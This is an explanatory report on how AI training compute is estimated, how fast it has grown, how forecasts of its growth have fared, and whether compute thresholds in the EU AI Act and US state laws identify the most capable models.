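For sparse models, the 6 × parameters × tokens formula should count only the parameters that each token passes through. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct count is therefore 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.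 Companies that keep their models secret rarely disclose either parameter count.

Chips can also store numbers in different formats. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, though less precisely. Epoch counts an operation as one operation whatever the format. This is the simplest rule, but it lets a developer double its measured compute on the same chips in the same time by switching from 16 to 8 bits. Over ten years, shorter formats have cut the power needed for a given amount of training about eightfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). Some of the recorded growth in compute therefore comes from the switch to smaller, less precise operations.

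DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, and pretraining took about 2.66 million chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed as the H100. If the estimator assumes 40 per cent utilisation, the chip method gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit speed and 7.6 × 10^24 with the 8-bit speed. The 16-bit figure is close to the correct count only because the estimator's errors about the format and the utilisation cancel out. The choice of speed will matter more on newer hardware. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts 8-bit arithmetic at 4.4 times the speed of 16-bit on Nvidia's Rubin chips.

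### Measurements of the trend since 2018

OpenAI published the first widely quoted measurement in 2018. In *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2017. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program at the end of that period, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition model at the start.

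Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 important systems from 1952 onwards for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. Then researchers took up deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, and the doubling time fell to about six months. In late 2015, a few companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other systems at the time. Compute for these larger models then grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

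Sevilla later became director of Epoch AI, which built its database from the one used in that paper. In 2024, with several times as many models, Epoch found that training compute had grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch's later *Data on AI Models* gave a factor of 4.4 a year for notable models since 2010. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020.

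| Measurement | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest training runs | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Important systems | 1952 to 2010 | 1.5 times | 20 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Important systems, without the very largest | 2010 to 2022 | 4 times | 6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large models | Late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
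| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Notable models | 2010 to 2025 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models at any time | From 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation in the table's growth rates comes from how the researchers chose their models and drew their trend lines, so the table doesn't by itself show that compute grew very fast, slowed down and then sped up again.

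OpenAI fitted a single trend line to only the largest training runs, over a short period that happened to end just after the jump in compute of late 2015. This made the jump look like steady growth. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to the very large models, so the jump appears as a gap between the two lines and growth after it looks slower. Depending on the method, the same few models, including AlphaGo Zero, can support a doubling time of 3.4 months or 10 months. The slower estimate fits later growth better. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, used at most about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have required an increase of more than 500 times by then.

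The choice of starting year especially affects the measured growth rate for language models. Before 2020, they used less training compute than the largest game-playing systems and were catching up, so a trend line that starts in 2017 is steeper than one that starts in 2020. Epoch's dashboard avoids the catch-up period by starting in 2020.

Estimates of growth also depend on which models are counted. Epoch calls a model notable if, for example, it improved on the best result in its field, was heavily cited or had more than a million monthly users. Many notable models aren't especially large. "Frontier" refers only to size, but Epoch's definitions vary. *Data on AI Models* uses the ten largest models by training compute at the time of release, while the dashboard's trend uses the top five. Under either definition, a model has to be larger each year to qualify. The frontier trend is therefore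 reasonable for tracking the leading developers, but it doesn't describe the typical developer.

The choice of sample and period seems to matter less now than it did in 2018. Epoch AI's recent figures for growth in training compute range from 4.4 to 5 times a year across different samples and periods, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times for frontier language models. That interval is still wide, because five years of growth at 6 times a year gives nearly eight times as much compute as five years at 4 times.

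### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying faster ones. The dashboard lists these three causes without showing how much each contributed, but other Epoch pages allow a rough estimate.

Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, use faster chips and train for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. The three factors multiply together, so this means a third on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows 5 times a year, longer runs contribute a yearly factor of the cube root of 5, or about 1.7, and more chips and faster chips together contribute the remaining factor of 2.9. The number of chips is probably the largest cause, according to *Data on AI Models*. If so, it contributed a factor of more than 1.7 a year, and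 faster chips contributed less than 1.7. This split is approximate because the figures cover slightly different periods and samples.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. According to the dashboard, the cost of training is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. If compute grows by a factor of 5 and cost by 3.5, each dollar buys 5 / 3.5, or 1.43, times as many operations as it did a year earlier. Epoch separately estimates from chip sales that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The two figures come from different data and roughly agree. *Data on AI Models* gave a lower figure for the growth of spending in 2025, a factor of 2.4 a year, for a different group of models.

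### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates by disclosing that most of the Claude models it had released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases considerably less. The statement appeared in Kaplan's article, and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, repeated it on X. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that the models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the state of the art.

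Early in 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Surprisingly, many of the later models also stayed below 10^26 FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed that threshold in February 2025.

According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so Anthropic didn't get the low number by leaving out this newer, less visible work.

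But the statement gives only an upper limit for most models, not a figure for each. Nesov thinks that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have exceeded that limit. The statement also applies only to released models. Kaplan's charts include three that Anthropic had kept in-house, from August, September and November 2026, and the last of these is the company's strongest model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article. Anthropic also did not explain whether it counted 8-bit operations in the same way as 16-bit ones.

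Another uncertainty is whether to count work that supports a training run without being part of it. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material that other models write). If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, whoever measures the smaller model's training compute has to decide whether to include the large model's operations. Anthropic didn't say how it had treated them.

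Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities over the past few years. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it, because Anthropic did not reveal which new methods each model used or how much each contributed, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because the disclosure supports the case it had been making since June for laws to apply from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. METR's embedded assessors are among the few outsiders who might be able to check Kaplan's claim.

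A company's total spending on compute is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to $140 million, or about 1.4 per cent of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. The rest could easily go on serving customers, running experiments and training other models. An outsider who assumed that Claude's training compute grew as fast as Anthropic's spending would therefore have overestimated it.

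Nesov's own correction shows how an estimate can go wrong. He had thought that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he revised two of his guesses about them, the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens per parameter:

| Guess | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 |
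| After | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 |

One number fell by less than a third and the other by half, but the total fell to about a quarter because the number of parameters counts twice in the calculation, once directly and once through the number of tokens. Nesov reduced his hardware estimate only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now also guesses that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which take twice as long to process. The new figures are still guesses, and fitting under Anthropic's limit is no evidence that they are right, because Nesov chose them to fit.

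### What the disclosure does to the trend line

Epoch's figure of 5 times a year rests largely on estimates of this kind, at least for recent years. If outsiders had always overestimated compute by a factor of 3, the growth rate would still be correct. It would be wrong if the early estimates were accurate and the later ones were not. This is a real possibility because developers used to publish much more. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed GPT-3's training compute in 2020 but not GPT-4's in 2023.

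According to the dashboard, the compute trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at 5 times a year. If the 2020 figures are right but the latest are 3 times too high, compute grew about 3,300-fold over that period. That is roughly 4.1 times a year, doubling every 5.9 months, and still within Epoch's interval of 4 to 6. If the latest figures are 10 times too high, the rate falls to roughly 3.3 times a year, below that interval, and the doubling time rises to 6.9 months. Both examples assume that all the recent estimates are too high. Anthropic's statement concerns only one company, so the real correction is probably smaller.

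The disclosure is weak evidence against the growth in training compute that Epoch has already measured, and may have almost no bearing on the years up to 2025. The line showing 10,000-fold growth runs from early 2020 to the second half of 2025, which suggests that the Claude models of 2026 have little influence on it. A model that used less than 10^26 FLOP would also probably not be in the top five by now, since several others have used more.

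In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by that September. A company may have trained a model at that scale without disclosing it. But Anthropic, which has some of the most capable models in the world, was mostly training models with less than a thirtieth of that amount, so it is also possible that the growth of the largest runs has slowed while models have continued to improve.

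The models trained with the most compute are no longer reliably the most capable. A trend line through the five largest training runs could be accurate and still leave out some of the systems regulators most want to know about. This has reopened the argument over compute thresholds.

Epoch does not seem to have responded publicly by 5 December, the day after the disclosure. Its dashboard dates from a month earlier, so the figure of 5 times a year doesn't reflect the disclosure. Epoch could correct individual entries if Anthropic published a number for each model. Anthropic gave only an upper limit for "most" of them, so Epoch can lower some of its estimates but can't tell by how much, or which ones to leave unchanged.

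## How is the growth of training compute forecast, and how well have forecasts done?

Epoch's figure of 5 times a year describes past growth, but a regulator planning its staff for 2030 needs to know how long that rate will last. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Four more years at the same rate would bring the largest run to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, while four years at 2.5 times a year would bring it to 2 × 10^28, 16 times less. Forecasters extend the past trend, project what developers pay for, or look for whatever will stop growth first. Many forecasts combine these methods.

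### Extending a fitted trend

Forecasters can plot the logarithm of each large model's training compute against its release date, fit a straight line and continue it into the future:

log10(compute) = a + b × years

The slope b is the number of tenfold increases in training compute per year. Epoch AI currently estimates it at 0.7 for the largest language models, or about fivefold growth per year (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

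Extrapolating the trend requires no theory about why compute grows, and it is hard to beat over a year or two. Over longer periods, errors in the estimated growth rate compound, and the trend line doesn't show when the causes of growth will run out. A company can keep doubling its yearly spending for much longer if it starts from $1 million than if it starts from $100 billion.

### Projecting the inputs separately

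A forecaster can instead split growth into its causes, estimate how fast each will grow, and multiply the results:

growth of the largest run = growth in spending on chips × growth in chip performance per dollar × growth in the length of the run × growth in the share of chips given to that run

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used a shorter version. Paul Scharre multiplied the cost of a training run, which already reflects its length and its share of the chips, by performance per dollar. The cost doubled every 9.7 months and performance per dollar every 25.2 months. Growth rates add when the quantities multiply, so

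1/9.7 + 1/25.2 ≈ 1/7.0

and compute doubles every 7 months. But few developers publish their costs, so Scharre had obtained the 9.7 months by subtracting the growth in chip performance from the measured growth in compute. Multiplying the two back together was bound to return the original trend.

The method becomes useful when the forecaster changes one of the inputs. In another projection, Scharre let the doubling time for costs lengthen by 1.5 months every year, as companies ran short of money. The largest run then costs $1 billion in 2027 instead of $3.6 billion. Scharre calls the 1.5 months arbitrary, but readers can see the assumption and dispute it. Epoch AI also treats chip performance, run length and the spread of compute across models as separate inputs when it forecasts how many models will pass a legal threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) addresses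 the same question.

### When longer runs stop paying

Training time is the input most likely to stop growing soon. Epoch AI examined 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If training time stops growing and nothing else changes, compute will grow by about 3.6 times a year (5 / 1.4) instead of 5. After three years, it will have grown 46 times instead of 125.

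The effect may be larger. Epoch also estimates that longer runs account for a third of the growth, in which case compute would grow only 2.9 times a year without them, or 25 times over three years. The figure of 1.4 is probably the better guide, because it comes from a direct measurement of large language models.

Epoch expects runs to stop lengthening because waiting has advantages. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date. By starting earlier, it gets more training time but commits itself to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r per year, the useful compute from a run of T years is proportional to

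T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch assumes that algorithmic progress triples the value of each operation every year and that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. So r = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer that trains for longer would have done better to start later.

Epoch's interval for the best length of a training run is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary from 2 to 6 times a year. With progress of 6 times a year, the formula gives less than six months. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the best length may be getting shorter.

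If past trends continue, training runs will reach the limit in May 2027, but the 90 per cent interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so developers may already have reached it. Compute growth doesn't have to slow then, because a developer could add chips faster or connect several sites for one run. Epoch also thinks that, with some engineering effort, developers can add new chips partway through a run, which makes starting early less of a disadvantage than the formula implies.

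### Looking for the limit that binds first

The remaining method is to estimate how large a training run the world could support, without using past growth. The forecaster estimates the largest run that each scarce resource allows and takes the smallest of these estimates. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) did this for four resources.

| Resource | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
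|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably run short first, followed by chips. Its estimate of power demand starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts, which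 is about six times what a very large aluminium smelter uses. Tripling Llama's 72 days of training gives about seven months, which is within the nine-month limit.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) later reached a similar figure by extending hardware trends, using data on more than 500 machines. If the trends continue, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch's researchers produced both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

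The limit on communication arises because a model's layers must run in order and signals take time to travel between chips. Developers can offset the delay by processing more text at once, but beyond a certain amount the extra text teaches the model little. Larger models then need more steps in sequence, and adding chips doesn't shorten those steps.

Data is the most uncertain of the four resources. Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words, and that images, video and audio could triple the usable supply. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the future of AI training, is more pessimistic and predicts that natural text will run out around the end of the decade. Text written by models could fill some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

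Epoch's 2024 study mostly left out money, which may matter more than any of these. The essay forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. This could happen if spending stopped rising. By Epoch's figures, compute would then grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which doubles about every 20 months. Training compute currently doubles every 5.2 months, about four times as fast.

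Developers also have to commit money earlier as their projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of them in about six months. A data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years, so the developer must order it before knowing how much its next model will earn. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, Amodei says that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and its revenue turned out to be $800 billion.

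The companies that build most data centres have less room to increase spending than they did. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference for a while, but how fast compute grows will then depend partly on lenders.

### The 2018 trend, extended to 2023

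The 3.4-month doubling time is the easiest forecast to score, because it failed so badly. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which set out the 2018 measurement, put AlexNet at about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times as much. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.45 × 10^23. DeepMind published it in October 2017. Google announced Gemini Ultra 74 months later, in December 2023. At the 2018 rate, the largest model should by then have used

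1.45 × 10^23 × 2^(74/3.4) ≈ 5 × 10^29 FLOP

Epoch's estimate of Gemini Ultra's training compute, which Scharre cites, is 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extended trend was more than 6,000 times too high. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual doubling time from AlphaGo Zero to Gemini Ultra was about eight months.

Part of the error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other models of its time and lay well above the fitted line. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the line at just over a million petaflop/s-days for the end of 2021. Extending the line two more years at the same rate gives about 10^28 FLOP, which is still more than 100 times too high. Starting a forecast from the latest record instead of the line can therefore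 add a large error, whatever the growth rate.

OpenAI did not predict that the trend would last until 2023. It said that growth might continue for several years and that cost would eventually limit it. Sustaining the trend until 2023 would indeed have been too expensive. At $2 per hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $700 billion.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, concluded within months that the trend couldn't last. According to Scharre's summary, he assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on a run and calculated that the trend would reach this limit in 2021 or 2022. He was right that the trend couldn't last, but spending never got close to the limit. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's final run cost about $50 million. Because growth slowed when companies were still spending a tiny fraction of what they could have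 afforded, forecasters should be wary of assuming that a trend will continue until it hits a known limit.

### Lohn and Musser's forecast of a slowdown

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser estimated how long the 3.4-month doubling trend could last. If the trend continued and the price of compute stayed constant, the largest training run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips would run out even sooner, because by the end of 2025 training one model would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied.

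They were right about the trend, and their central assumption, that no one would pay such sums, held, but they were wrong to expect that progress would then have to rely on much more modest increases in compute. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest runs grew about 1,600-fold, roughly quadrupling each year. This growth was far slower than the 2018 rate but still extremely fast.

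Lohn and Musser's assumption about communication between chips proved wrong. They called managing this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted developers could split the work across many more chips. Their example of a difficult project used 4,480 chips. Meta used 16,000 for Llama 3.1 two years later, and the leading machines of 2025 had more than 100,000.

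Their illustration of a future GPT-4 also shows how a forecast can be close for the wrong reasons. They imagined a model with 17.5 trillion parameters and calculated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice Epoch's estimate for the real GPT-4. But leaks suggest that the real model had only about 1.8 trillion parameters, a tenth as many, and was trained on far more text for its size than their formula assumed.

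### Scoring the CNAS and Epoch projections

Scharre extrapolated from GPT-4's training compute in 2022, doubling it every 7 months. This gives 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP for 2024, 8 × 10^27 for 2027 and 2.8 × 10^29 for 2030. The table fills in 2025 and 2026 using the same rate. It also shows the path to Epoch's figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030 if compute quadruples every year, the rate Epoch used in 2024.

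| Projection | Year | Projected FLOP | Largest known run | Projected ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 rate, from AlphaGo Zero | 2023 | 5 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^25 | More than 6,000 |
| 2018 rate, from the fitted line | 2023 | 10^28 | 8 × 10^25 | More than 100 |
| Scharre | 2025 | 7 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| Scharre | 2026 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2026 | 8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.6 |

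Scharre's projection did well for 2025. Its cost estimate of about $650 million in 2022 dollars was also close to the roughly $700 million that Grok 4's compute would cost at $2 per H100-hour. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster whose work Scharre reviews, estimated that training would cost between $300 million and $1 billion by 2025, a range that includes the Grok 4 figure.

Scharre's figure for 2026 is about five times the compute of the largest publicly known training run. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, but starting the projection from GPT-4 was also risky, because that model used about ten times as much compute as the typical large model of its time. Scharre acknowledged this and described the figures as projections of current trends, not predictions.

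The assumption about spending limits has been less accurate. Scharre thought that large corporations could spend up to tens of billions of dollars a year on training, and that beyond this only governments could keep up. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and capital spending across the AI industry was approaching $1 trillion a year. The limit may still hold for a single training run, since no known run has come anywhere near it. Companies have much more money for AI than Scharre expected, but they spend most of it on things other than individual training runs.

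Epoch's 2024 study can't be fully judged before 2030, and it estimated what was possible, not what developers would do. Its assumption about power has held so far. Epoch expected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and by mid-2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Chip supply also looks sufficient. Epoch estimated that a single run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, and companies had bought about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, although a single run could use only some of those chips.

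It is still unclear whether any developer will want such a run. If the record for training compute is still 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have to grow about 4.5 times a year for the next four years to reach 2 × 10^29, which is faster than Epoch assumed.

### What the supply of chips allows

Current hardware data are a better guide to the next few years than an old trend line. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the total computing power of all AI chips in existence has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will gradually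 fall to the same rate.

The compute used in the largest training runs can't grow 5 times a year forever if the chip supply grows only 2.5 times a year. Longer runs can cover a factor of 1.4 of the twofold yearly gap, and the largest run has to use a larger share of the world's chips to cover the rest. Once runs stop getting longer, that share has to double every year. If it started at 2 per cent, it would reach 100 per cent in less than six years.

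Leading laboratories still have room to expand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. Epoch considers these estimates more tentative than its usual data because it had to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI models, advertising and cloud customers.

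OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and these growth rates continued, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For the industry's computing power to quadruple each year, its capital spending would have to more than double annually, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

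The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. This estimate rests on only ten record-holders, and the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year when Epoch varied the data to reflect its uncertainty. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. In June, Epoch expected that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027, and that two would have more than twice its capacity by January 2028. The record will therefore probably grow in jumps, and a forecaster who measures growth during 2027 could mistake a pause for a lasting slowdown.

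### Why total compute can grow while the largest run does not

Colossus 2 could already support a much larger training run than any on record. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the whole site could perform about 5.9 × 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days, or complete a run more than 25 times as large (1.3 × 10^28 FLOP) in 8.6 months. But a data centre often isn't used as a single training cluster. xAI, for example, agreed in May to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

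The size of a developer's largest training run is its total compute multiplied by the share it gives to that run. If a company's compute quadruples in a year but it cuts that share from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, its largest run stays the same size. Developers now have several other uses for their compute, which could reduce the share left for the largest run.

Serving users is the most obvious use of chips that competes with training, because it earns the money that pays for everything else. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI's power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a May 2026 finding by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. A developer with paying customers waiting gives up revenue whenever it reserves chips for a long training run.

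Research spreads compute across many small experiments. A laboratory that runs a thousand experiments of 10^24 FLOP each uses 10^27 FLOP in total, twice as much as Grok 4, but no single experiment comes near the record for training compute. Better methods from those experiments can make a larger run unnecessary, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of this research, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had already listed the automation of research among the most likely reasons for compute trends to change, along with shortages of chips or energy, nervous investors and strict regulation.

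Reinforcement learning also competes with pretraining for compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, with a pretraining loss of 0.876 against 0.902. But o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to figures from Kaplan that IT之家 reports. Such results give developers a reason to use their next chips for reinforcement learning. Outside estimates often miss this compute, so some of the apparent pause in the largest runs may be growth that the estimates didn't count.

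The hardware already exists for a training run ten times larger than the current record, so regulators shouldn't treat that record as an upper limit. A developer that decided to use the hardware could finish such a run within a few months, much less time than the AI Office has needed to fill a senior post.

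## Do compute thresholds point regulators to the right models?

Forecasts of training compute matter to regulators mainly because compute thresholds decide which developers have extra duties. The AI Office has about 37 people to examine the most capable models. The office needs a threshold that identifies the models most able to cause large-scale harm, early enough to test them, without including dozens of harmless ones.

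### The thresholds and their legal effect

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Status in December 2026 | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | 10^23 | In use since 2025 | A sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | A presumption of systemic risk, which brings duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
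| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | A published report on each new model, and reports of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties close to California's |
| Anthropic's proposal for a federal law | 10^25 | Proposed | Safety duties for large developers |

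The EU's threshold is flexible. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its test results or number of users, and can change the threshold itself without new legislation. California combines compute with company size. Any developer whose model exceeds 10^26 FLOP has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of in-house models.

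### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds are the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to have more capabilities, including dangerous ones. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures do more damage.

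Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. A developer could stay below the threshold by using less compute, but would normally end up with a weaker model. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold spares small companies from the rules.

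Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold as an initial filter, so that the regulator learns of a model that passes it and the developer has to study the model's risks. The results of that study, not the threshold, would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. If a law requires precautions from the start, they think the developer should be able to drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

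Using compute thresholds only to select models for further examination answers part of the criticism of them. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooked what thresholds are for. They accept that some high-compute models pose little danger and that some low-compute models could pose a lot. But including a harmless model wastes some of the examiners' time, while leaving out a dangerous one may mean that nobody examines it. That favours a low threshold, as long as the regulator has enough staff to deal with the false alarms.

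The claim that compute is hard to hide has weakened since 2024. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. Only about 1,100 chips are needed to finish it in 8.6 months, which Epoch estimates is the best length for a run. By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s. After Anthropic revealed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used, backslashN called it bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Such agreements assume that clusters too small to monitor are not dangerous.

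### How many models will pass the thresholds

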